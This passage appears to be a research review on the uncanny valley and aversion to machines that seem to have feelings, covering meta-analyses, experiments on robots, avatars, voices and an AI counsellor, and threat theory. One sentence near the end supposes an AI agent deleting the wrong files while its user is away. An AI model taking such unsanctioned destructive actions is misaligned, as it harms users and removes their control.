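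People can dislike a machine without finding it eerie, for instance because it is ugly or slow, and they can like something they do find eerie. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) gives the example of the train conductor in the film *The Polar Express*, whom viewers may find warm as a character but uncanny as computer animation. Avoidance is also an ambiguous sign of unease. When researchers let people stop looking at a figure early, boredom was a stronger reason for stopping than feeling unnerved.

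Eeriness is similar to fear, but people can fear a flood or a speeding car without finding it eerie. Mori suggested that eeriness protects people from dangers close at hand, such as corpses, and not from distant ones, such as storms. In practice the two feelings are hard to separate. Ratings of eeriness rise and fall with ratings of fear and disgust, and Diel and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that a questionnaire can distinguish uncanny figures from other things that cause similar emotions. Corpses and zombies, which both appear in Mori's essay, are poor test cases because they would horrify people however human they looked.

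### Evidence for the drop

Diel and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of the uncanny valley, combining 247 results from 72 studies that had tested the effect statistically. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The overall effect was large, at 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), meaning that the typical uncanny figure scored about one standard deviation worse than the figure it was compared with.

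The size depended on how researchers had made the figures:

| Technique | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Distorting the features or proportions of a face | 1.46 |
| Comparing existing robots, animated characters and people | 1.20 |
| Rendering the same figure more or less realistically | 0.99 |
| Morphing one image into another in steps | 0.94 |

Distorted faces produced the largest effect, but they are weak evidence for Mori's curve. A photograph of a person with misplaced eyes is disturbing because someone has distorted it, whereas Mori's claim is about machines that look increasingly human.

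The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that people like an almost human figure less than a moderately human-like one. A preference for real humans over androids isn't enough to support it, because people would also have that preference if liking simply rose with human-likeness. Diel and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 for the drop into the valley, against 1.34 for the climb from the valley to a real human. They think the difference comes partly from the questions researchers ask. People may find a lifelike android more familiar and attractive than a mechanical robot but also creepier, so questions about liking tend to miss the drop, and questions about eeriness detect it better.

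The overall figure is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and removing the 66 least precise results lowered the estimate to 0.68. Diel and colleagues also excluded 26 eligible studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect, mostly for results that were not significant. However, the distribution of significance levels looked like that of a real effect, not one created by selective publication.

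Another weakness of comparing existing robots and characters is that the pictures often differ in lighting, pose and facial expression. Only three studies standardised their pictures, and their combined effect of 0.82 was not statistically significant. With so few results, the estimate is too imprecise to show that standardising the pictures removes the effect.

In *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs tested the shape of the curve. They included only studies that used real robots, rather than drawings, avatars or morphed images, and that measured human-likeness and likability with the Godspeed questionnaire. This left 49 studies with 131 evaluations by 3,556 people, who had met a robot or seen it in a photograph or video. They then fitted a curve that could bend twice, as Mori's does.

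Mara and colleagues found that likability rose with human-likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the human-likeness scale, without dropping. But their data included almost no robots in the range where Mori's theory predicts a drop. The median human-likeness score was 2.61 out of 5, and scores above 3.5 were very rare. A third of the ratings were for NAO, a small plastic humanoid that nobody could mistake for a person. They therefore conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject Mori's central claim. They might also have missed a drop because they measured likability and not eeriness.

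Their data don't support Mori's claim about movement. People rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones but not as more likable, and movement did not change the shape of the curve. The test was weak, since only 19 of the results came from still robots and the people coding the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. But an earlier review by Kätsyri and colleagues also found no consistent support for the claim.

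A few experiments have found the whole uncanny valley curve. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, single out one by Mathur and Reichling, who showed people photographs of real robots' faces and asked how friendly or creepy each one seemed. Ratings rose with human-likeness, fell for faces that were almost human, and rose again. In another experiment, by Tu and colleagues, 255 people aged 18 to 87 rated robot faces. Young and middle-aged people liked and trusted the nearly human faces less, but among people aged 60 or over, liking and trust kept rising with human-likeness.

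### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed many causes for the drop. Four of the main ones make different predictions:

| Explanation | Why a figure is eerie | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched features | Some parts look more human than others | Artificial eyes in a realistic face are eerie, but a uniformly artificial face is not |
| Uncertainty about category | The observer can't tell whether it is human | The figures that are hardest to classify are the eeriest |
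| Avoidance of disease or death | It shows signs of illness, death or danger | Only people and animals can be eerie, and the more human the worse |
| Unmet expectations | It looks human but fails to behave like one | Eeriness depends on what the observer expected, and can fade as expectations adjust |

There is only weak evidence that near-human figures unsettle people because they are hard to classify as human or machine, although this is the most obvious explanation. The figures people find eeriest are not always the hardest to classify. A skeleton, for example, is eerie but easy to recognize.

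Diel and MacDorman (2021) compared explanations directly in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* by asking 136 people to rate ten kinds of picture for eeriness and coldness. Some pictures used the Thatcher illusion, in which a face looks grotesque because its eyes and mouth are upside down, and others applied the same change to cats and houses. Other pictures showed diseased body parts, faces with distorted proportions, and "greebles", which are invented objects that belong to no familiar category.

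The houses and greebles are useful because they can't be ill or pass for human. If eeriness is a defence against disease or danger, an altered house should not be eerie. The explanation based on avoiding threats correctly predicted seven of the nine significant effects, the one based on mismatched features six, and the one based on uncertainty about category only three.

Configural processing performed best, predicting eight of the nine. In this theory, people recognise familiar things such as faces by the arrangement of their parts, so they notice even small departures from the usual pattern. A theory based on unusual features also scored eight, once the researchers added the assumption that the effect grows with human-likeness. Diel and MacDorman warn that the scores depend partly on which comparisons they chose. They used only still images and did not test unmet expectations.

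Other findings suggest that eeriness comes from violating a pattern people know well. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that expertise in a category makes its abnormal members seem more uncanny. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* points out that disease-avoidance theories have difficulty explaining why a slight change to a familiar face is unsettling, since such a change is not necessarily a symptom of anything. Disease avoidance may still contribute in some cases, such as when skin has a corpse-like colour.

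Studies seem to disagree about whether mismatched features cause unease. Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for this explanation and much less for others. In a later meta-analysis, however, Diel and colleagues found that neither swapping features between faces nor pairing a figure with the wrong kind of voice had a reliable effect on average. Part of the disagreement may be about classification. Supporters of the mismatch theory count enlarged eyes on realistic skin as a mismatch, while Diel and colleagues treated distorted proportions as a separate technique, which had the largest effect.

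People can feel this unease after only a glance. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports it in people who had seen an image for a twentieth of a second, so a figure can cause it without disappointing anyone through its behaviour. However, people could keep thinking about the image after it vanished, so this result does not rule out doubts about what they had seen as a cause.

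Unmet expectations may matter more once a machine starts to act. In an experiment by Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano, which Alipour and colleagues describe, 48 people played a guessing game with a robot whose face the researchers had altered to make it uncanny. Their discomfort fell after the robot introduced itself, before the game began, and did not change reliably after that. Some who had called the robot "dead or not real" later found it more alive and relatable. They may have adjusted their expectations or simply got used to the face.

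### Talking avatars and synthetic voices

Most people who use AI at the end of 2026 do not see a robot, so it matters whether the effect extends to on-screen faces and to voices. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) reviewed 29 studies in which people interacted live with an animated character, for example by answering its questions or playing a game with it. Eight of the studies found significant evidence of the effect. Most of the others did not test for it and mainly assessed how attractive the character was.

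The eight positive studies are fairly weak evidence. On a standard checklist of research quality, the reviewers rated five of them moderate and three weak. Most of the 29 studies give no exact length for the interactions. The average among those that do was 11 minutes, and no study followed people over time. An avatar that seems eerie in a short session might seem unremarkable after a month, or become tiresome.

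People also didn't always withdraw from characters that made them uncomfortable. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* describes a study in which people felt less comfortable with a talking face that had more facial expressions and found it less natural, yet were nearly twice as likely to respond to it with words like "yes" or "aha". In another study, users who found a character uncanny kept making eye contact with it.

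More realistic avatars are not always eerier. Song and Shin found that a celebrity's avatar was less uncanny when it was hyper-realistic than when it looked like a cartoon, perhaps because people expect it to resemble the celebrity. The type of display may also matter. Mal and colleagues found that realistic virtual humans were eerier than abstract ones on an ordinary monitor but not in virtual reality, where they tested only 26 people.

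An avatar with the user's own face can be especially unsettling. Weisman and Peña showed each participant a talking head that looked like the participant. The talking head did not lower trust directly, but it made people feel more eeriness, which was associated with less trust in messages written by the AI.

There is little evidence on voices alone. Only two of the 53 studies reviewed by Alipour and colleagues used a voice without a picture or text. In one of them, Kühne and colleagues found that the most human-like speech did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust. But Diel and colleagues found a significant effect in studies that distorted voices, though it was smaller than for morphed images.

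These results are compatible if a damaged human voice unsettles people but a good synthetic one does not. That would also fit Akbulut and colleagues' report that people place greater emotional trust in realistic voices. People do complain about flat synthetic voices, but often because they dislike them rather than find them eerie. In one study, 68% of the people who heard an unemotional character criticised its "irritating, bland voice tone".

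These studies may not apply to the voice modes of current chatbots. Both reviews of talking characters and trust ended their searches in 2024. In the studies of live interaction that stated how a character worked, the character usually followed a script. Someone who speaks to ChatGPT hears a fluent voice that can respond to almost anything, so eeriness might come from a badly timed pause or a misplaced laugh rather than the sound of the voice.

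Theories about the arrangement of facial features cannot explain unease about a text chatbot, which has neither a face nor a voice. Unmet expectations could explain it, since fluent writing may lead a user to expect an understanding that the chatbot then fails to show. The unease could also arise because a chatbot can seem to have feelings even without a body.

### Eeriness and trust

Findings are mixed on whether people trust a machine less when it seems eerie. Of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 41 tested whether eeriness affected trust or a related measure, such as how competent the machine seemed or whether people intended to follow its advice. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and 10 reported no effect, with some studies counted in more than one group. The reviewers accepted each research team's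 own interpretation, so these counts reflect the researchers' conclusions, not the strength of their evidence.

A robot's role can affect how much its appearance reduces trust. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly human-like robots and presented each robot as either a hotel clerk or a tutor. The almost human robot made people most uneasy. Trust dipped for robots of intermediate human-likeness, but less so when they were presented as tutors, which may be because people judge a tutor more by expertise than by looks.

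How an artificial character behaves can matter more than how eerie it looks. Dai and MacDorman gave 441 people an online consultation with a virtual doctor, who appeared either as a real person or in one of four artificial versions. Beforehand, people rated the three-dimensional animation as eerier than the cartoon or the real doctor. Eeriness did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice. People were more willing to follow it when the doctor was friendly and empathetic.

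Forty-six of the 53 studies measured trust or related judgements only by self-report. One reason is that in 42 studies people saw only pictures, videos or transcripts of the machine, so they had no occasion to rely on it. Observing trust requires a working machine, a decision that carries some risk, and a chance for the person to accept or refuse the machine's help. Lifelike androids are also hard to obtain.

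Self-report can create a link between eeriness and trust that would not appear in behaviour. A person who has just called a face creepy may call it untrustworthy to be consistent, or because one bad impression affects all their answers. Reported trust may also be only weakly related to reliance. In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but whether they relied on its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

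Seven of the 53 studies observed behaviour. In the best known, by Mathur and Reichling, people also played an investment game, deciding how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. The amounts followed the same curve as the ratings, with less money for robots in the valley. Alipour and colleagues regard this as perhaps the strongest evidence that eeriness reduces trust, but when Diel and colleagues included the amounts in their meta-analysis, the effect was not statistically significant. The players also saw only a face, and the money wasn't real. People interacted with a machine in real time in only two of the seven studies, and both measured how competent it seemed. None of the 53 studies observed whether people trusted an eerie machine while they were dealing with it.

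## Unease at a machine that seems to have feelings

Unease about a text chatbot may be explained by the uncanny valley of mind, the hypothesis that a machine becomes unsettling when it seems to have a human-like mind, whatever it looks like. Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, describe the effect as an aversion to machines that behave, think or even feel too much like people.

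Researchers use the word "valley" loosely here. Mori's curve rises again when a figure looks fully human, but it is unclear whether people would warm to a machine again once its mind was human enough. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, doubted that any machine at the time had enough mental ability for researchers to test this.

### The argument

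Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, supplied the argument on which much of this research rests. It has three steps:

1. People believe that feeling is essential to being human and that machines fundamentally lack it.
2. A machine that seems to feel therefore violates what they expect of machines.
3. Violations of deep-rooted expectations make people uneasy.

People think a thing's essential qualities stay fixed whatever it looks like. Someone who sees a robot with expressive eyes therefore still believes that machines can't feel, even though the eyes suggest that this one does, and the conflict unsettles them. A machine that plans causes much less conflict. As Gray and Wegner put it, "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things".

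If unease comes from a mismatch between a being and the mind people expect it to have, a human who can't feel should be unsettling too. Explanations based on odd-looking faces don't predict this.

### A robot's face and a computer that feels hunger

Gray and Wegner first tested the argument with Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. They recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each person one of two 12-second films. One film showed the robot's human-like face, and the other showed it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. Viewers then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, and how capable they thought the robot was of feeling pain and fear, planning actions and controlling itself.

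Viewers who saw the robot's face felt more unease than those who did not (1.77 against 1.32). They also rated the robot higher on experience, meaning the ability to feel (1.71 against 1.30), but not on agency (1.87 against 2.00). Gray and Wegner then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. The results suggested that the face caused unease at least partly by making the robot seem able to feel. Ratings of experience predicted unease (β = 0.42), but ratings of agency did not (β = −0.05).

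These differences are near the bottom of the scale. Even the people who saw the face mostly denied that the robot could feel, and few can have been badly unnerved. The analysis also can't show whether the unease or the belief that the robot had a mind came first, because people rated both in the same sitting. Someone who already finds a face creepy may be more likely to see fear in it.

To rule out appearance as the cause, Gray and Wegner gave 45 other people a questionnaire about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, some that it could plan ahead and control itself, and some that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel. This effect is far larger than that of Kaspar's face.

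The result still comes from about 15 people per version of the questionnaire. Participants also believed the description almost completely, rating the feeling computer's capacity for experience at 4.53 out of 5, and few users are that sure about a chatbot. The choice of feelings matters too, because a hungry computer has needs that it might act on, and a frightened one might be suffering. Either thought could make readers uneasy even if the computer didn't violate their expectations, and no version described a computer with only pleasant feelings.

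*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, later reported four online experiments with written descriptions of a new generation of robots. As the argument predicts, participants found a robot described as able to feel eerier than one described as able to plan and control itself. But they also found the planning robot eerier than a robot with no mind, whereas the planning computer in the earlier work had caused little unease. A robot has a body to carry out its plans, so some of this reaction may be about losing control rather than about a human-like mind.

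Yam et al. (2021) took apparent feelings away from humanoid robots. According to Jang and colleagues, people then found the robots less uncanny because they saw less feeling in them.

### Is feeling what sets humans apart?

The experiments on robots and computers rest on the assumption that people see feeling as the mark of a human being. People expect machines to think more than they feel. Before the Korean students in Jang and colleagues' experiment met an AI counsellor, they rated AI counsellors in general at 4.25 out of 7 for agency and 2.93 for experience. But 2.93 is well above the minimum of 1. People can believe more or less firmly that machines can't feel, and those who believe it less firmly have a weaker expectation for a machine to violate.

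A harder problem is that, in Gray and Wegner's own data, feeling didn't stand out as the thing that separates people from machines when participants were asked directly. They asked 28 people how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" characterise typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored much higher overall (7.20 against 1.26 on an 11-point scale), but people associated both humans and computers with agency more than with experience, and the gap between humans and computers was no wider for feeling than for planning.

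Gray and Wegner argue that people's stated views of the human mind centre on agency, while their deeper emotional expectations centre on experience. They support this with a third experiment, in which 44 people saw a picture of a man and read one of three descriptions of his mental capacities. The table shows average unease on a scale of 1 to 5, alongside the results for the computer.

| | Ordinary | Planning changed | Feeling changed |
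|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1.22 | 1.36 (can plan) | 3.27 (can feel) |
| Man | 1.88 | 1.98 (can't plan) | 2.88 (can't feel) |

As predicted, people were uneasy about a man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear. They were no more uneasy about a man who couldn't plan than about a normal man. The parallel between unease at machines that seem to feel and unease at humans who can't is the best evidence for the argument, because a theory about how robots look can't explain the reaction to the unfeeling man.

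It doesn't fully settle the matter, though, because Gray and Wegner infer the deep expectation from the unease and then use the expectation to explain the unease. The word ratings, the only measure of the belief that didn't depend on unease, showed no evidence of it. A man who feels neither pain nor fear also sounds dangerous, which is a simpler reason to be wary of him. Gray and Wegner themselves compare such people to psychopaths.

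Children have this reaction too. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel cite research in which nine-year-olds found robots more or less scary depending on whether they thought the robots had human-like minds.

### The same conversation, from people or from AI

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had people watch a machine that seemed to have feelings, rather than imagine one from a written description. In virtual reality, 92 people observed two digital characters, a man and a woman, talking in a plaza. The news site ZME Science reports that the pair complained about the tiring heat, and that the woman then said she was frustrated at having so little free time and annoyed at a friend who was late.

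Stein and Ohler showed all participants the same scene but gave them different explanations of it. Some participants believed that people were controlling the characters, and others that a computer was. Within each group, some believed that the characters were following a script and others that they were acting on their own. The characters seemed eerier to people who took them for autonomous AIs than to people who thought humans were controlling them. Jang and colleagues point out that the two groups did not differ in how human-like or attractive they found the characters.

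This is cleaner evidence than the films of Kaspar, since nothing on the screen differed between the groups. Changing people's belief about who was speaking was enough to make ordinary small talk eerie. The experiment doesn't show which part of that belief caused the unease. An autonomous program that sympathises with someone may be unsettling because it seems to feel, because it acts alone, or because its sympathy looks like a pretence, which is closer to a moral objection. The groups were also small, with about 23 people in each of the four.

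### Appearance against apparent feelings

Karl MacDorman, a co-author of the large meta-analysis of the appearance effect, raised the main challenge to the hypothesis in 2024. He combined 10 experiments in a meta-regression, which pools separate studies and tests which of their features are associated with larger effects. As Jang and colleagues summarise his result, a machine's physical appearance often had a stronger effect on how eerie it seemed than the feelings researchers ascribed to it. Descriptions of feelings had a negligible effect when people could also see the machine.

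The finding matters because so much of the evidence for the uncanny valley of mind consists of written descriptions. People who read only that a robot feels fear have little else to react to, whereas those who also see a picture or film can react to the robot's face. MacDorman's result also suggests another reading of the Kaspar experiment, that the odd face unnerved people directly and the extra feeling they saw in it was a by-product.

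In *Matter Over Mind*, an experiment by Ratajczyk and three colleagues, 116 people played a spoken game in virtual reality with a character that looked like either a robot or a human. The researchers told them either that another user controlled the character or that it was an autonomous AI capable of emotion. Participants found the robot-like character eerier than the human-like one. Whether they believed they were dealing with an AI or a person made no significant difference to eeriness.

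The apparent contradiction with Stein and Ohler may come from what participants did in the two experiments. Stein and Ohler's participants listened to characters complain and sympathise. Ratajczyk's played a game in which a character's feelings may hardly have come up, and labelling a character "AI" doesn't by itself make it seem to have feelings. Ratajczyk's experiment also had only about 29 people for each combination of looks and supposed mind, so it could have missed a modest effect.

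Ratajczyk's participants thought that a robot run by an AI and a human figure run by a person behaved more realistically than the two mixed combinations, and they tended to like characters more when the behaviour seemed more realistic. The team concludes that people react to signs of feeling when those signs violate their expectations, and not because the signs are eerie in themselves. This conclusion keeps the second and third steps of Gray and Wegner's argument, but makes the expectation depend on the particular character and not just on whether it is a machine.

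MacDorman accepts that mind perception matters for AI without a body and expects its influence to grow as AI advances. In their joint comment, Stein and MacDorman agree that people like or dislike a robot mainly because of how it looks, but also because of the mind they ascribe to it. Most of the AI that people use at the end of 2026 has no body. A chatbot in a text window has no appearance to outweigh what it says about itself, so its users may respond more like people reading a written description than like people watching a film of a robot. The comparison is imperfect, because a user can question the chatbot and form an opinion over weeks.

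### Who reacts most strongly

People differ in how much a feeling machine bothers them. Grundke and colleagues tested four possible reasons in two preregistered experiments. The first had 391 German speakers, mostly young, and the second had 617 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a robot called Ellix, described as either a plain tool or a machine that could think and feel. They found the robot with a mind eerier, by 0.98 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. Because Ellix gained thoughts and feelings together, the experiments can't separate the effects of the two, or the effect of feeling from that of independence.

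The effect was weaker in people with a greater affinity for technology, meaning an interest in exploring technical systems. The table shows how much eerier the robot with a mind seemed, in points on a 7-point scale, to people one standard deviation below and above the average on two traits.

| Trait | German speakers, low | German speakers, high | Americans, low | Americans, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
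| Affinity for technology | 2.00 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Negative attitudes towards robots | 1.07 | 1.96 | 1.10 | 1.63 |

People more enthusiastic about technology reacted less strongly, but even those well above average in enthusiasm rated the thinking, feeling robot about a point eerier than the tool.

The result for negative attitudes is less informative than it looks, because Grundke and colleagues measured them with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which includes a statement about unease at robots with real emotions. Someone who agrees with that statement and then reports unease about Ellix has answered nearly the same question twice.

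The tendency to anthropomorphise, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether a car has free will, had no significant effect. This is surprising if unease depends on seeing a mind in a machine, because some people see minds more readily than others. But the written description told everyone that Ellix could feel, so participants didn't have to infer a mind themselves. There may also be a small effect that each experiment was too weak to confirm. For each standard deviation increase in anthropomorphising, the gap between the two robots shrank by 0.26 points among the German speakers (p = 0.080) and by 0.28 among the Americans (p = 0.056). Two estimates this similar are unlikely to be pure chance. If the effect is real, it fits the first step of the argument, because people who half believe that their car has a will don't firmly expect machines to lack minds.

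Grundke and colleagues also expected followers of monotheistic religions, which set humans apart from the rest of creation, to react more strongly to the robot with a mind. They didn't in either sample. German speakers who were more religious found both robots somewhat eerier, and among the Americans religion made no difference.

### Machines that detect feelings

A machine can also recognise its users' feelings without seeming to have any itself. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, an earlier pair of experiments, Grundke's team told 335 Americans about a version of Ellix with more than 100 sensors that observed people's eyes, faces, voices and movements. One group read that the robot could tell what people were thinking, such as whether they knew the answer to a question. Another read that it could tell what people felt, such as whether they were anxious about answering. A third read only about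 the sensors.

The thought-reading robot was the eeriest, scoring 4.01 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for the emotion-reading robot and 3.50 for the one that only had sensors. In a second experiment with 536 people, the thought-reading robot again scored higher than the emotion-reading one, by almost the same margin (4.08 against 3.38). The effects were modest, at 0.35 and 0.37 standard deviations.

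Gray and Wegner found that people think a machine that can feel is eerier than one that can plan. But when a machine reads human minds, Grundke's team found, people think access to their thoughts is eerier than access to their feelings. The team suggests that people are used to others noticing their emotions and know how to hide them, but have no practice at hiding their thoughts.

Recognising emotion therefore doesn't seem to blur the line between humans and machines. Stein and Ohler propose that empathy and social understanding are among the most distinctively human traits, yet people found a robot that could tell when others were anxious no eerier than one that couldn't. This evidence suggests that a chatbot that notices a user's sadness is less likely to cause unease than one that says it is sad, although no one in these experiments talked to a machine.

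However, the comparison robot may have hidden some of the effect. It scored 3.50 for eeriness, while the plain tool versions of Ellix in the later experiments scored 1.91 and 2.40 on the same three questions. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the most likely cause of the gap is the robot's sensors. People who dislike a machine that watches their eyes and analyses their voice are worried about surveillance, which is general concern about AI.

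### An AI counsellor that talks about itself

Jang and colleagues came closer to how people now meet apparent feelings in AI. Their 193 participants, all students at Korean universities, each had one short chat with an AI counsellor called Cure about academic stress, relationships and managing time. Cure's picture was either a faceless robotic device or a photograph of a woman. The researchers also varied how much Cure disclosed about itself:

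- With no disclosure, it stated facts, such as that many people struggle because of high expectations.
- With low disclosure, it talked about students it had counselled: "They told me they felt overwhelmed and frustrated."
- With high disclosure, it claimed the experience as its own: "At the time, I felt overwhelmed and frustrated."

The whole conversation followed a script, and participants replied by choosing from ready-made answers. A separate group of 41 adults read all three kinds of message and, as the researchers intended, attributed more experience to Cure with each step, from 3.24 to 3.78 to 4.34 out of 7.

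The same words had different effects with different pictures. The table gives average ratings out of 7, adjusted for how much mind the students attributed to AI counsellors beforehand.

| Rating | Machine-like: none | Low | High | Human-like: none | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Trust | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |
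| Authenticity | 3.89 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 2.88 | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| Sense of being with someone | 2.76 | 3.45 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 3.20 | 2.82 |

Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little. When it claimed feelings of its own, that closeness fell almost to its starting level. With the human-like counsellor, intimacy, trust and authenticity all rose as disclosure deepened, and only the sense of being with someone peaked before the deepest level. The differences in trust and authenticity between the three machine-like versions were too small to be reliable on their own, so intimacy is the clearest result.

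Students' ratings of inappropriateness were low and about equal in all six groups, including those with deep disclosures, so it is unlikely that Cure had simply overshared for a first session. Jang and colleagues conclude that a strong claim to an inner life clashes with what people expect from something that looks like a machine.

Three features of the experiment limit that conclusion. The first is that the researchers did not measure eeriness. Closeness and trust can fall because a machine is unsettling or because it is unconvincing. The second explanation has some support, since students rated the machine-like counsellor as less human-like and less lifelike when it claimed to have feelings than when it reported other people's (3.26 against 4.24). Gray and Wegner argue that a machine becomes unsettling because it seems to feel, but these students seem to have dismissed the counsellor's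 claim to have feelings.

The low- and high-disclosure scripts also differ in more than depth. At low disclosure, Cure reports what other people felt, which is believable for a counselling program. At high disclosure, it claims a past that it can't have had. The drop could therefore be a reaction to an obvious falsehood, and a program that expressed a mild feeling of its own might get a different reaction. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which arose because they wanted every group to receive the same information about mental health.

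The other weakness is in the data behind the peak. The researchers excluded 21 people, all from the group with the machine-like counsellor and low disclosure, because an unusual number of responses had arrived in that group within a short time and the respondents differed from the rest of the sample before the chat began. That is a good reason to suspect those answers, and the researchers disclosed the exclusion and published an analysis that includes those 21 people. But 31 people remained in the group on which the whole curve depends, and the researchers had not preregistered the study, so there is no public record that they set the exclusion rule before they had the results.

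With no disclosure, students trusted the human-like counsellor much less than the machine-like one (3.19 against 4.12), and even its deepest disclosures only raised trust to about the level the faceless device had with no disclosure. A photograph of a woman on something that calls itself an AI may have seemed false from the start. Ratajczyk describes a similar pattern in an online chat experiment by Go and Sundar, in which people responded less favourably to an agent with a human-like picture if they knew it was a chatbot. The counsellor's disclosures may have raised trust more by offsetting that mismatch than by creating closeness.

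Neither picture resembles the plain text window in which most people use a chatbot, and Jang and colleagues did not include a version without a picture. There, deeper disclosure might bring users closer to the chatbot if they imagine a person behind the words, as some research suggests they do, but it might undo any closeness already gained if they keep a machine in mind. Other work that Jang and colleagues review suggests that some users may feel discomfort. In one study, a chatbot answered people's painful stories with painful stories of its own, and some participants found its emotional language unsettling. In another, people felt more uncanny discomfort with a chatbot that had an animated human figure than with a simpler one, as MacDorman's emphasis on appearance would predict.

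## Threats to human uniqueness and human control

If people are bothered by an AI counsellor's claim to have felt overwhelmed, one reason may be that they think of feelings as belonging to humans, since the claim itself can't take anyone's job or injure anyone. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files while its user is at lunch is worrying because the user isn't in control of it, and it would be worrying even if it didn't resemble a person at all.

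### Symbolic and realistic threats

Social psychologists separate these two reactions in integrated threat theory, which they developed to explain prejudice between groups. A realistic threat is a danger to something tangible, such as jobs, resources or physical safety. The translator who expects AI to take her work feels this kind of threat. A symbolic threat is a danger to a group's idea of itself, including its values and whatever makes it different from other groups. Some robot researchers call this "identity threat". Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, apply the theory to AI and count human uniqueness among the things a symbolic threat puts at risk.

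Human-likeness should cause mainly symbolic threat. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, explain why by drawing on research about human groups. People want their groups to be distinct, and they understand their own group partly through its differences from others. They also compare humans with machines to work out what is essential to being human. A machine that is too similar blurs the boundary between humans and machines, even if it doesn't move.

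Ferrari and colleagues compare a robot that can pass as human to an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its criteria, like a self-declared vegetarian who eats meat. Groups tend to treat impostors harshly once they discover them. A robot's ability to pass as human may seem to dilute what being human means, even though the robot doesn't decide to do so.

Machines that act independently should mainly cause realistic threat, because they can do damage before anyone notices. A driverless lorry poses this danger even though it doesn't look human. Stein, Liebold and Ohler make a similar distinction in a model that Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*. In this model, people may dislike an autonomous machine because of a nearby threat, such as losing control or the machine coming too close, or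 because of a more distant threat to human uniqueness.

The same cue can pose both symbolic and realistic threats. Many people see choosing one's own goals as part of being human, so a machine that does so may be a symbolic threat as well as a realistic one. An android that passes for a person could also be a realistic threat, because it could deceive and rob someone.

Some evidence suggests that people feel symbolic threat in addition to realistic threat. Giger and colleagues describe work by Waytz and Norton in which participants felt more threatened and uncomfortable imagining robots replacing them in tasks that require emotion than in tasks that require thinking. People would lose the work either way, so the extra discomfort is probably about which abilities the robots would take over. Alternatively, participants may have expected robots to do the emotional work badly.

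### Robots that people could mistake for humans

Ferrari and colleagues tested their argument with photographs of three kinds of robot. The mechanical ones, such as a four-legged explorer that Toshiba built for the Fukushima nuclear plant, didn't resemble people at all. The humanoids walked on two legs but were obviously machines. The androids were close copies of a human body.

In the first study, 182 Italians each saw one kind of robot and rated four statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The statements were that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and would soon control humans. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for damage to humans and their identity.

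In the second study, 51 psychology students rated all three kinds and answered three questions about whether each kind blurred the boundary between humans and machines.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, first study | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Damage, second study | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurring the boundary, second study | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

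Androids scored worst on every measure, as the argument predicts. But a score of 4 on this scale means "neither agree nor disagree", so people in the first study on average disagreed that even androids would damage humanity. The students were just above neutral about androids, but they had seen the robots side by side, which makes differences stand out, and 49 of the 51 were women, who had been more worried than men in the first study (2.91 against 2.44).

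The studies are also relevant to the uncanny valley of mind. Participants in the first study thought androids more capable of feeling than mechanical robots (2.39 against 1.35), but androids seemed more damaging because of how human they looked, not because of these ratings. In MacDorman's analysis of eeriness, appearance also mattered more than apparent feelings whenever people could see the machine.

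In the second study, blurring the boundary explained part of the androids' effect on perceived damage but left a substantial part unexplained. This reasonably supports the idea of a symbolic threat, but two of the measures make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The measure of human appearance includes the statement that the robot looks *too much* like a human. People who agreed were already objecting to the robot's appearance, so it is unsurprising that they also expected damage.

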